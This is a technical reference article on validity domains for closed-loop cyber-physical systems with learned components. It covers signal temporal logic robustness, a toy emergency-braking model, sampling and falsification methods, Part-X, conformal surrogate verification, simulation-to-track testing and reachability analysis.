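# Validity domains for closed-loop systems with learned components

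## What a validity domain is, and the systems it is defined for

A validity domain is the set of circumstances in which a system meets its specification. The term is used in the verification of cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, aircraft and medical devices in which software controls a physical process. An engineer chooses a system and a requirement, such as "the car never hits the obstacle ahead", and asks which starting conditions, parameters and outside influences lead to runs that meet the requirement. One complete choice of these conditions, parameters and influences is called an environment behaviour. The validity domain contains every environment behaviour that leads to a run meeting the requirement, and the violation set contains the rest.

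Formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems against requirements, usually aims for a yes-or-no answer. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes its standard form. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns "yes", or "no" with a run that breaks the property. For an emergency brake the answer is "no", which is uninformative because no brake can stop a fast car in time when an obstacle appears five metres ahead. It is more useful to know the conditions under which the brake starts to fail. These are harder to determine when the brake relies on a trained neural network, because the outcome then also depends on the network's mistakes.

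### Two systems that contain a neural network

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia study an automatic emergency braking system. A camera photographs the road, and an image classifier, which is a neural network, labels each picture by whether it shows a vehicle ahead. Radars measure the distance to anything within 30 m. A controller uses these readings and the speeds of the car and the obstacle to compute the time to collision and choose one of four modes: safe, warning (the driver should brake), braking (the car brakes by itself) and collision mitigation (the car brakes fully to soften a coming crash). This is a closed-loop system because the controller, vehicle, sensors and surroundings affect one another in a cycle. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes its distance from the obstacle, which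 changes the next picture.

A classifier's error rate on stored test photographs does not account for the feedback loop between the classifier and the car. One missed detection may have no effect if the next frame corrects it, but if the same miss repeats for two seconds at 17.9 m/s (40 mph), the car travels 36 m without detecting the object. So it makes sense to write the requirement for the whole car. Seshia and colleagues also recommend this because it is unclear how to specify "recognises humans" exactly, whereas a minimum distance to every object is easy to state.

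The other recurring system steers an aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet is an experimental neural network Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. It takes an image from an on-board camera and estimates the cross-track error, the aircraft's offset to the left or right of the runway centreline. A controller turns the estimate into a steering angle. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) require that the offset not exceed 2.5 m for more than ten time steps. They had no information about the training images, so they treated the network as a black box and varied six values in a flight simulator: the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the cloud type, the rain, and the aircraft's starting offset from the centreline (up to 8 m), position along 2,000 m of runway, and heading (up to 30 degrees off the centreline).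 Each choice of these six values is an environment behaviour for TaxiNet.

### Simulators, traces and a toy model

Dreossi and colleagues define a system as a simulator, M = (S, U, sim). S is the set of system states and U the set of input values. The function sim takes the state, the input and the time at one step and returns the state at the next. Start it in some state, feed it a sequence of inputs, and the result is a trace:

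(t₀, s(t₀), u(t₀)), (t₁, s(t₁), u(t₁)), …, (tₙ, s(tₙ), u(tₙ))

It is enough to be able to run sim without knowing its equations. Dreossi and colleagues call the simulator "gray-box" because they assume some knowledge of the learned components, each of which maps a feature vector (here a picture) to a label.

Since sim is a function, each environment behaviour gives exactly one trace. This requires treating any random sensor noise as an input. Otherwise the system could stop safely on one run and crash on the next under the same behaviour, which would then not clearly belong to either set.

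The braking model of Dreossi and colleagues includes a four-speed automatic transmission and the staged modes above, which make it too complex to work through by hand, so this reference uses its own simplified model. A car drives at speed v, at most 17.9 m/s, towards a stationary obstacle at an initial gap d of at most 60 m. Once braking starts, the car slows by 4 m/s² until it stops. A camera triggers braking if it detects the obstacle beyond 30 m, and a radar that never fails triggers it at 30 m or less. The ranges for speed, gap and radar match those in the original model, but the deceleration is just a round number. In the original, a camera detection beyond 30 m only puts the system into warning mode, whereas here it triggers braking.

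With perfect perception, the car brakes immediately, wherever it starts. After t seconds the gap is d − vt + 2t². The car stops after v/4 seconds, leaving a gap of d − v²/8. If this is negative, the car needed more road than it had. The toy model lets the car continue through the obstacle, so the negative gap measures how much more road it needed.

### How to read G(dist > 0)

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a language for properties of quantities that change over time. Its smallest formulas are inequalities such as dist > 0. Formulas can be combined with "not", "and" and the temporal operator "until", which connects what holds now with what must hold later, within a stated time interval. Two abbreviations built from "until" suffice here. F_[a,b] φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at some moment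 between a and b time units from now, and G_[a,b] φ ("always") is true if φ holds at every such moment. Without an interval, G covers the whole trace, so a trace satisfies G(dist > 0) exactly when dist is positive throughout.

What a requirement means depends partly on how long the simulation runs. In *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues explain that, on a finite trace, "always" means only that no violation occurred while the trace lasted. For example, a toy car that starts at v = 16 and d = 28 still has 4 m of road and a speed of 8 m/s after two seconds, so a two-second trace satisfies G(dist > 0), even though the car collides at about 2.6 seconds. With perfect perception, five seconds are enough for the toy model because every car has stopped by then.

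TaxiNet's requirement nests the two operators. If the ten steps are consecutive, it becomes G(F_[0,10] (|offset| ≤ 2.5)), which means that at every step the aircraft must be within 2.5 m of the centreline either then or at one of the next ten steps. The aircraft can therefore be farther out for at most ten steps in a row.

True or false is a crude verdict on a physical quantity. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, observe that it puts a marginal violation and a gross one in the same class, although a little noise or a slightly wrong model parameter could reverse the marginal one. They build on a measure from Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and attach a number to each pair of formula and trace, the robustness value. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

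- An inequality f(x) ≥ 0 (or f(x) > 0) has the value f(x).
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over its interval, "always" the smallest.

For G(dist > 0), the rules give the smallest gap in the trace. In the toy model with perfect perception, this gap is d − v²/8.

Bartocci and colleagues list two properties that make the number useful. First, a positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it doesn't. Second, if a trace satisfies the formula with value r, every trace that stays closer to it than r at each moment also satisfies the formula. For example, a toy car that stops with 7 m to spare has the value 7, and it remains safe under any disturbance that changes the gap by less than 7 m throughout. A value of exactly zero does not determine whether the trace satisfies the formula.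 A car at 16 m/s with 32 m of road stops just as it touches the obstacle, which violates dist > 0 but would satisfy dist ≥ 0.

For a single inequality about distance, these values are in metres, but a formula that also limits speed compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. Donzé and Maler show that a signal that meets its condition early can have the same value as one that barely makes the deadline, and they define a separate time robustness to tell the two apart. Dreossi and colleagues mistakenly define the value of an inequality of the form p < 0 as p, which is negative when the inequality holds. But their reported numbers follow the normal convention, with collisions around −24 and safe runs between 7 and 13.

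### The validity domain and its complement

For a model M and an STL formula φ, Dreossi and colleagues define the validity domain U_φ as the subset of U for which the traces of M satisfy φ. The violation set is its complement, U_¬φ = U ∖ U_φ. They use U somewhat loosely. In the triple (S, U, sim), it is the set of input values at a single step, but they note that a validity domain can contain initial conditions or entire input histories. For validity domains, it is safest to read U as the set of environment behaviours. The verifier's "yes" is then the special case U_φ = U.

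For the toy model a behaviour is a pair (v, d), and with perfect perception

U_φ = {(v, d) : v²/8 < d}.

At v = 12 and d = 25, the car needs 144/8 = 18 m to stop, so it stops 7 m before the obstacle and the point belongs to U_φ. At v = 16 and d = 28, it needs 256/8 = 32 m, which is 4 m more than the gap, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s and the point belongs to U_¬φ. The boundary between the two sets is a parabola that reaches a gap of about 40 m at the top speed, and every starting speed is safe at larger gaps.

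U_φ covers 78% of the area of the rectangle of starting points. This percentage is not the probability of a safe drive, because a validity domain doesn't measure how often each behaviour occurs, and even a small violation set can contain the conditions drivers encounter most often. The model and the formula determine U_φ, so it also differs from an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which someone has decided a system should operate.

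A validity domain is a property of the whole model, including the network. If the camera fails to detect the obstacle, a car that starts 50 m away brakes only at 30 m, and some pairs (v, d) of initial speed and initial distance move out of the validity domain. These pairs form the region of uncertainty, which has its own section. Strictly, then, the environment behaviour includes the camera pictures as well as v and d. But there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1000 × 600 pixels, the size that Dreossi and colleagues consider, and no one can map a set over all of them. They start by assuming that the classifier is always correct, which leaves a map with two axes, v and d.

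### Why input signals need a finite description

Like pictures, signals that vary over time are an obstacle to computing a validity domain. If the car ahead can move, for example, the environment behaviour includes its acceleration over the next 20 seconds. That acceleration is a function of time whose value can vary freely at every instant, and no computer can search or store a set of arbitrary functions. An engineer therefore has to choose a family of signals described by a few numbers and compute the validity domain over those numbers.

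A common choice is to hold the signal constant between a fixed number of evenly spaced control points and give each input a range. With five control points over 20 seconds, the lead car's acceleration becomes five numbers, so with v and d, the domain is a seven-dimensional set. *ARCH-COMP 2019* (Ernst et al., 2019), the report of a competition between tools that search for violations, describes this format as one of two options. Under the other, participants chose their own description of the signals, which had to be reasonable and could not use outside knowledge of where the violations were. The report on the latest round, *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026), keeps both options, distinguishing arbitrary piecewise continuous signals from constrained ones.

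The choice of control points affects which violations can be found. With control points four seconds apart, the lead car cannot brake sharply for one second and then release. If only that kind of braking causes a collision, the computed violation set is empty, and the system looks safe because the description leaves out the dangerous behaviour. More control points make this less likely, but each adds a dimension to the search. A validity domain is therefore always relative to a description of the inputs, and a safety claim is incomplete without that description.

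For images, a scene can similarly be described by a few meaningful quantities, such as position, brightness or weather, from which a renderer produces the pixels. Torfah and colleagues vary six such values for TaxiNet. This approach has the same weakness, since a network may fail on something the list omits.

### An older meaning of the same term

Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) define "validity domain" differently in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*. They start from a recorded trace x and a formula φ with unknown parameters, such as the time s and the threshold p in G_[0,s] (dist > p). Their validity domain D(x, φ) is the set of parameter values that make the formula true of that one trace. They had experimental science in mind, where the behaviour is given and the researcher wants a compact description that fits it.

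The toy model shows how the two meanings relate. The trace that starts at v = 12 and d = 25 has a smallest gap of 7 m, so in the older sense, the domain of G(dist > p) for this trace is the set of all thresholds p below 7. If the formula covers only the first second, the domain is every p below 15, because the car is still 15 m away when that second ends. In the sense of Dreossi and colleagues, the threshold is fixed at p = 0 and the starting point varies. For G(dist > p), both domains are slices of the set of triples (v, d, p) with d − v²/8 > p, the older one with the behaviour (v and d) fixed and the other with the formula (p) fixed.

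The two senses are easy to confuse because the older one also appears in work on closed-loop systems. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Models* describes a procedure that first finds the tightest parameter values consistent with the current traces, then looks for model behaviours that violate the resulting requirement. Its "validity domain" is the set of parameter values from the first step. The second step looks for members of what Dreossi and colleagues would call the violation set. From here on, "validity domain" always means a set of environment behaviours.

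### Inner and outer approximations

Outside toy models, no one has a formula like v²/8 < d for the boundary. Computation gives a set that differs from the true validity domain, and how that set can be used depends on whether it includes points outside the domain or omits points inside it.

An inner approximation is a subset of the true validity domain, so every behaviour in it is safe. It may leave out other safe behaviours, so a system that relies on it will sometimes stop or raise an alarm unnecessarily. An outer approximation contains the whole validity domain and possibly more. Every behaviour outside it violates the specification, but a behaviour inside it may violate it too. Showing that a system is safe to operate therefore requires an inner approximation, while proving that a violation is certain requires an outer one.

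Asarin and colleagues obtain both an inner and an outer approximation for their parameter sets, and the same idea works in the toy model with perfect perception. If a starting point is safe there, so is every starting point with a lower speed and a larger gap. If one simulation starts at v = 16 and d = 40 and ends safely, the whole rectangle with v at most 16 and d at least 40 is safe, and this rectangle is an inner approximation. If another starts at v = 16 and d = 28 and ends in a crash, every point with v at least 16 and d at most 28 is unsafe, and the rest of the map is an outer approximation. Neither approximation is exact. A car at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m is safe, since it needs only 12.5 m to stop, but it lies outside the inner approximation. The outer approximation includes a car at 17.9 m/s with a gap of 35 m, which will crash. Further simulations that start between the two rectangles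 shrink the region left undecided.

An inner approximation also matches the environment assumptions that Seshia and colleagues ask designers for, which must be sufficient for the property to hold. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, which define U_φ itself. But a running system must be able to check its assumptions efficiently, so Seshia and colleagues accept that a designer may have to settle for a stronger assumption, which defines a smaller set.

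The rectangles depend on an ordering that does not hold for neural networks. More distance and less speed always help a braking car, but no such rule applies to the brightness of a picture or the position of a car across the road. Dreossi and colleagues found that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to recognise a car in either lane and miss one in the middle, so success at two positions does not guarantee success between them. Without an ordering or some other guarantee, a finite number of simulations shows the outcome only at the points simulated. A map extrapolated from those points can wrongly include some conditions and wrongly exclude others, so it is in general neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

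## Computing the domain by simulation

Simulation tools such as Breach, which Dreossi and colleagues use, approximate a validity domain by running the simulator on chosen environment behaviours and inferring the results for the others. The methods differ in how they choose which behaviours to run and in what they assume about the rest.

### Grids, Halton points and lattices

Running the simulation at each point on a grid requires the fewest assumptions. For the toy braking model, a grid of 100 speeds and 100 gaps takes 10,000 runs, and each run labels one cell of the map as safe or unsafe. The method assumes only that every point in a cell has the same outcome as the point tested, which is false in every cell that the boundary between safe and unsafe crosses.

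The number of runs in a grid grows exponentially with the number of axes. With 100 values on each of five axes, a grid requires 10¹⁰ runs, which take 317 years at one run per second. Even ten settings for each of TaxiNet's six scene values would require a million flight simulations.

A grid also repeats values. The 10,000 runs of the toy model try only 100 different speeds, so if the gap did not affect the outcome, 99 of every 100 runs would be redundant. Low-discrepancy points avoid this by spreading evenly without lining up. Their star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin of the unit square, between the share of the points inside the box and the box's area. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, list it among existing measures of how well a set of tests covers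 a space.

The Halton sequence is a simple way to generate such points. Write the number of the point in base 2, reverse the digits and put them behind a decimal point. Point 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The second coordinate uses base 3, where 6 is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. Each further axis gets the next prime as its base. Stretched to the toy model's ranges (17.9 m/s and 60 m), the first six points are:

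| Point | Base 2 | Base 3 | Speed v (m/s) | Gap d (m) | Road needed, v²/8 (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | safe |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 2.5 | safe |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 22.5 | collision |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 2.2 | 26.7 | 0.6 | safe |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 11.2 | 46.7 | 15.6 | safe |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 | safe |

Five of the six points are safe, or 83%, compared with a true share of 78%. No speed or gap occurs twice, and the engineer can stop or continue at any time because later points fill the spaces left by earlier ones. For a fixed number of axes, the discrepancy of N Halton points shrinks nearly as fast as 1/N, while that of random points shrinks like 1/√N.

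With many axes, the early points are less evenly spread. The seventh and eighth axes use bases 17 and 19, so the first 16 points on those two axes are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on up to (16/17, 16/19), which lie almost on a diagonal. None of those 16 tests combines a high value on one axis with a low value on the other.

In lattice sampling, the engineer fixes the number of points N in advance and picks one whole number per axis. The i-th point's coordinate on each axis is the fractional part of that axis's number times i/N. With N = 5 and the numbers 1 and 2, the points are (0, 0), (1/5, 2/5), (2/5, 4/5), (3/5, 1/5) and (4/5, 3/5). A good choice of whole numbers spreads the points very evenly, but adding a few more points later breaks the pattern.

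An engineer cannot tell from any of this when to stop testing. Adimoolam and colleagues propose a coverage measure called cell occupancy, which divides the input space into l equal cells, counts the N_c cells that contain at least one test, and takes log N_c / log l. The logarithms keep the number readable in high dimensions, but they also make coverage look higher than it is. A test suite that reaches 100,000 of 10¹⁰ cells scores 0.5, although that is only 0.001% of the cells.

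They also prove a modest guarantee that a search that keeps entering new cells will find a violation after finitely many runs. The guarantee assumes that the robustness value changes continuously with the inputs, that some ball of fixed size contains only violations, and that the cells are small enough. How small they must be depends on the size of the ball, which isn't known beforehand.

### Bisection where the outcome is monotone

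In the toy model, a longer gap never turns a safe start into a collision. For each speed there is thus a single threshold, and bisection finds it by halving. At 12 m/s, where the true threshold is 18 m, the seven runs go as follows:

- 30 m is safe, 15 m is not.
- 22.5 m and 18.75 m are safe.
- 16.88 m and 17.81 m are not.
- 18.28 m is safe.

The threshold lies between 17.81 m and 18.28 m, an interval of 0.47 m, which is narrower than the grid's 0.6 m spacing. Repeating this for 100 speeds takes 700 runs instead of 10,000.

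The result also covers more than the grid's map, because each safe run implies safety at every lower speed and larger gap. For a speed between two tested ones, the safe gap of the faster one applies. The 700 runs therefore give a staircase-shaped inner approximation of the domain without relying on statistics.

Such a split, in which moving one way along any axis never leads back out of the safe part, is called a monotone partition. In *Learning Monotone Partitions of Partially-Ordered Domains (Work in Progress)*, Maler (2017) describes one application, finding good parameter values when each parameter's influence is monotone. However, bisection saves runs along only one axis. With five axes of 100 values each, it takes seven runs in each of 100⁴ columns, or 700 million runs in total. Axes such as image brightness also lack the ordering that bisection needs.

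### Searching for violations with the robustness value

Falsification searches for a single environment behaviour that violates the specification, rather than mapping the domain. The search can be treated as minimising the robustness value, which is negative when the specification is violated. An optimiser simulates a behaviour, computes its robustness value, picks another behaviour expected to have a lower value, and repeats until the value is negative.

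Suppose a search in the toy model starts at v = 10 and d = 40, where the value is 27.5. It moves to v = 14 and d = 30, where the value is 5.5, and then to v = 16 and d = 28, where the value is −4, which is a collision. The search has found a member of the violation set in three runs. If the optimiser continues, it moves towards the fastest car and the shortest gap, where the value is lowest, and does not locate the parabola that bounds the domain.

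The search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a point where the value is lower than everywhere nearby but still positive. Adimoolam and colleagues try to prevent this by alternating between two kinds of search. A classifier divides the input space into regions of higher and lower robustness, and random sampling then concentrates on regions that are less robust or less explored. A local optimiser called CMA-ES starts from the worst points found and descends further. On a difficult property of a powertrain benchmark, the combination found a violation with every random seed they tried, whereas neither random sampling nor CMA-ES alone found one.

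What an engineer can conclude when a falsification search finds no failures is an important open question, according to *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021). Falsification tools are fast because they use each result to choose the next test, so the tests cluster where the optimiser predicted failures. The number of tests and the share that fail therefore give little information about the rest of the space.

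### What 299 clean runs prove

Independent random runs can put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Let p be the probability that an environment behaviour drawn from a fixed distribution violates the specification. The probability that n independent runs are all clean, meaning free of violations, is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1% or more, the probability of 299 clean runs would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, so after 299 clean runs an engineer can state with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%. In general, the 95% limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million runs.

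The argument doesn't depend on the number of axes or on how the system works inside, which makes it attractive for systems with neural networks. It requires the engineer to fix n beforehand. If one of the runs fails, the engineer can't discard it and continue to 299; a test plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the same statement. If the engineer repairs the system, the count starts again from zero.

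The statement also holds only for the sampling distribution, which may differ from real traffic. The 299 clean runs do not show where the remaining 1% lies, which a validity domain is supposed to show.

### Part-X: boxes labelled by a statistical model

Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, gives up some of this generality and returns a map. It divides the input space into boxes and labels each box as satisfying, violating or undecided. Starting with the whole space as one box, it works as follows:

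1. Simulate a small number of points spread over the box (at least 10 in their simplest experiments) and compute the robustness values.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these values. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness at every untested point and attaches a standard error to each prediction.
3. Add ten more runs, one at a time, where the model expects the biggest improvement on the lowest value so far.
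4. Estimate from the model a lower limit for the smallest robustness in the box and an upper limit for the largest. If the lower limit is above zero, the box is satisfying. If the upper limit is below zero, it is violating.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen axis and treat each half in the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size or the budget runs out.

The method continues to run some simulations in labelled boxes, mostly where the model still predicts some chance of a violation, and removes a box's label if the new runs contradict it. Each box has its own Gaussian process, so the method can handle a robustness function that jumps from one part of the space to another, whereas a single smooth model would blur the jump.

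Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume that Part-X mislabels. The proof assumes that the robustness function is bounded and piecewise smooth, that each Gaussian process passes a cross-validation check, and that its parameters are known, but the algorithm estimates those parameters from the same few runs. The bounds are also weak for realistic numbers of runs. Each box multiplies the guaranteed probability by 1 − δ, where δ is at least (ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n for a box with n runs and significance level α. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, δ is at least 0.13, so with twenty such boxes the guaranteed probability is at most 6%.

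The measured results are much better than that. On three standard two-dimensional test functions, with 5,000 evaluations per repetition, Part-X's Gaussian processes estimated the area where the function is negative as 1.628, 0.304 and 17.67. Monte Carlo estimates from 150,000 evaluations were 1.626, 0.302 and 17.03. Counting every violating and undecided box as negative is more cautious and gives 1.90, 1.18 and 32.0, so an engineer who trusts only the satisfying boxes can exclude a substantial safe area.

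They then applied Part-X to a simplified model of an F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system. The environment behaviour consists of the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the requirement is that the altitude stay above zero for 15 seconds. They repeated the analysis 50 times for each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 runs per repetition, and did the same with uniform random sampling.

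| Starting altitude (ft) | Repetitions in which Part-X hit a violation | Repetitions in which uniform sampling did | Violating share of the input space, by Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 2,338.4 ft, none of the 250,000 uniform runs produced a violation, so the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that violations make up at most 0.0012% of the space. The bound is correct, but the system can still crash from this altitude, as Part-X found in four of its repetitions. At 2,350 ft, neither method found a violation and the confidence interval for the share includes zero, which Pedrielli and colleagues call inconclusive. They leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or run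 more simulations in the boxes that look worst.

The share is the probability that a uniformly drawn input violates the requirement. They describe it as the probability that a violating input exists, which is incorrect because a violating input certainly exists if the true share is above zero.

With only three inputs, the F-16 problem is also small. Pedrielli and colleagues name scaling to more dimensions as future work.

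### Surrogate models with conformal inference

Part-X's labels are only as accurate as its Gaussian processes. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) removes this dependence by measuring the model's error. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists a 2022 conference version and a 2024 journal version that adds a comparison with risk-aware verification.

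The engineer first chooses a probability distribution over the environment behaviours. For a given region, the algorithm draws, say, 100 behaviours, simulates them and computes their robustness values. It uses half of the runs to train a surrogate model, which can be any regression model that predicts the robustness value from the behaviour without a simulation. It uses the other half to calibrate the surrogate. The algorithm computes the absolute prediction error for each of these 50 runs and sorts the errors in ascending order. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the error at position ⌈(50 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 49, the second largest, as the margin.

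With probability at least 95%, the robustness value of a new behaviour from the same distribution is then within this margin of the surrogate's prediction. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 errors, so it exceeds the 49th smallest calibration error with probability at most 2/51. The guarantee holds however bad the surrogate is, but a poor surrogate has large errors, which make the interval wide and perhaps useless.

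To label a region, the algorithm finds the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions in it and widens this range by the margin at both ends. If the predictions for a region of the toy model run from 3 to 9 m and the margin is 2 m, the widened range is 1 to 11 m. This range is entirely positive, so the region counts as safe. If the predictions started at 1 m instead, the widened range would include zero, and the algorithm would split the region and draw new runs in each part.

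A safe region here is weaker than an inner approximation, because up to 5% of the behaviours in it may violate the specification, and these may all lie in one corner of the region. Fan and colleagues point out that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over the draws and not at every point. Splitting adds another problem, because the algorithm keeps a region when its interval is positive, and among regions selected this way the share of wrong labels can exceed 5%. Fan and colleagues extend the guarantee to the union of all safe regions with a short argument from total probability that doesn't account for this selection.

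They tested the method on systems that included a learned controller. In a lane-keeping simulation, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers a car towards the centre of its lane, and the car must stay within 0.025 of the centreline from second 2 to second 15. Of the space of starting offsets and angles considered, the method labelled 77.2% safe, 22.0% unsafe and 0.8% unknown. For the mountain car, a textbook problem in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to get up a hill, it labelled 88.7% safe and 11.3% unsafe. The mountain car map had 364 regions with 100 runs each, so it took at least 36,400 runs to cover a two-dimensional space, more than the 10,000 in the toy model's grid.

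The unknown shares are small partly because the algorithm marks a region unsafe if it reaches the minimum size without a verdict and any run in it failed. In the F-16's ground collision scenario, the method marked 96.1% of the space unsafe. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this result matches uniformly sampled ground truth less well than their others do. They attribute the poorer match to an outcome that is highly non-monotonic in the starting angles, and suggest using more runs per region or a different surrogate.

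The errors went the other way for a simulated artificial pancreas. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the method declared the whole ten-dimensional space of meal times and sizes safe with 95% confidence, although 6.6% of it was unsafe according to Fan and colleagues' own ground truth. A guarantee that holds on average allows some excess over 5%. But these experiments used only ten runs per region, which leaves five for calibration, and the formula then requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration runs. Fan and colleagues claim that the method gives the required guarantee with any number of samples, but this is true only if the interval may be infinite.

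The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution changes, for instance because the patient's eating habits change. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* cites later methods that allow for such a shift, both for predicting which states a system can reach and for monitoring it at runtime.

A map of labelled boxes can also come from proofs instead of simulation. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) does this for a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with random transitions, whose parameters are not fixed. Its algorithm divides the parameter set into boxes where the model provably satisfies the requirement with the desired probability and boxes where it provably does not. It stops when these boxes cover a user-chosen share of the set's volume. The proofs eliminate statistical error, but they require the model's equations, which a black-box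 simulator doesn't provide.

### The computed domain belongs to the simulator

Even a perfectly computed validity domain for the simulator may not apply to a real car. That depends on how closely the simulated traces follow the real ones, which more simulation can't settle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a test track to check this.

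The simulation used a digital copy of part of a test site in California, including its buildings and road surface, built from laser scans and photographs. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three parameters describe the pedestrian's behaviour: the delay before the first step (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 s). The distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always exceed 2.5 m, written G(dist > 2.5 m). Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated this requirement.

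From these they chose seven tests: two that failed in simulation, three that were safe but close to failures, and two that were safe with safe neighbours. They did 23 runs in total on the track, using a Lincoln MKZ driven by Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.5 software and a pedestrian dummy pulled on a platform. Of the 8 runs of tests that failed in simulation, 5 violated the requirement on the track (62.5%), including one collision. Of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track (93.3%).

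This clearly worked as a way of choosing track tests, since random tests from a space with 2% violations would rarely have produced a failure. Choosing tests well matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

The track results are much weaker evidence that a simulated validity domain holds on the road. One of the 15 runs of simulated-safe tests failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if one treats the runs as independent. The failure was also serious, because the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian on the track after staying 5.85 m away in simulation. Another test had a minimum distance of 4.78 m in simulation, but its five track runs gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

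To separate the simulator's errors from those caused by imprecise track equipment, Fremont and colleagues measured what the pedestrian dummy had done in four of the runs and re-simulated each run five times with these values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two timed paths in metres or seconds. The simulated paths were on average between 5.1 and 10.9 away from the real one. They also differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7. The inputs were identical and the simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. In such a set-up, a map over the three pedestrian parameters has no sharp boundary unless the software's timing counts as part of the environment behaviour.

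With a bound on the Skorokhod distance, an engineer could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road by counting a behaviour as safe only if its robustness value exceeds the possible deviation. In the toy model, requiring a margin of 5 m shrinks the validity domain from 78% to 69% of the rectangle. In the seven tests by Fremont and colleagues, the largest simulated margin was 3.45 m, less than the smallest deviation they measured, and they conclude that their simulator isn't yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

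## Computing the domain with reachability guarantees

Reachability analysis takes a whole cell of starting points and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from that cell. If this set contains no violation, every starting point in the cell is safe. A simulation covers only one starting point, so the outcomes between simulated points must be inferred from statistics or an ordering. Reachability analysis avoids this inference, but it needs the system's equations or another model that gives reliable bounds.

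### How a proof covers a whole cell

This example uses the toy braking model with perfect perception and the cell of starts with v between 16 and 17 m/s and d between 36 and 40 m. In one second of braking, a car at speed v covers v − 2 metres and loses 4 m/s. The analysis calculates the smallest possible gap one second later from the smallest current gap and the highest speed, and the largest possible gap from the largest current gap and the lowest speed. Repeating this gives the middle columns of the table. The last column starts from the upper half of the cell.

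| Time | Speed (m/s) | Gap from the whole cell (m) | Gap from the upper half (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16 to 17 | 36 to 40 | 38 to 40 |
| 1 s | 12 to 13 | 21 to 26 | 23 to 26 |
| 2 s | 8 to 9 | 10 to 16 | 12 to 16 |
| 3 s | 4 to 5 | 3 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| 4 s | 0 to 1 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Standstill | 0 | −0.1 to 8 | 1.9 to 8 |

The fastest car in the cell needs 17²/8 = 36.1 m to stop, slightly more than the shortest gap, so the final range includes zero and the cell is undecided. The algorithm then splits the cell at d = 38. Every car that starts in the upper half stops with at least 1.9 m to spare, which certifies that half. The lower half remains undecided, but splitting it at v = 16.5 certifies its slower part, since a car at 16.5 m/s needs only 34.0 m to stop. The two splits certify three quarters of the original cell. Only about 0.05% of the original cell leads to a collision,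 in the corner with the highest speed and the shortest gap.

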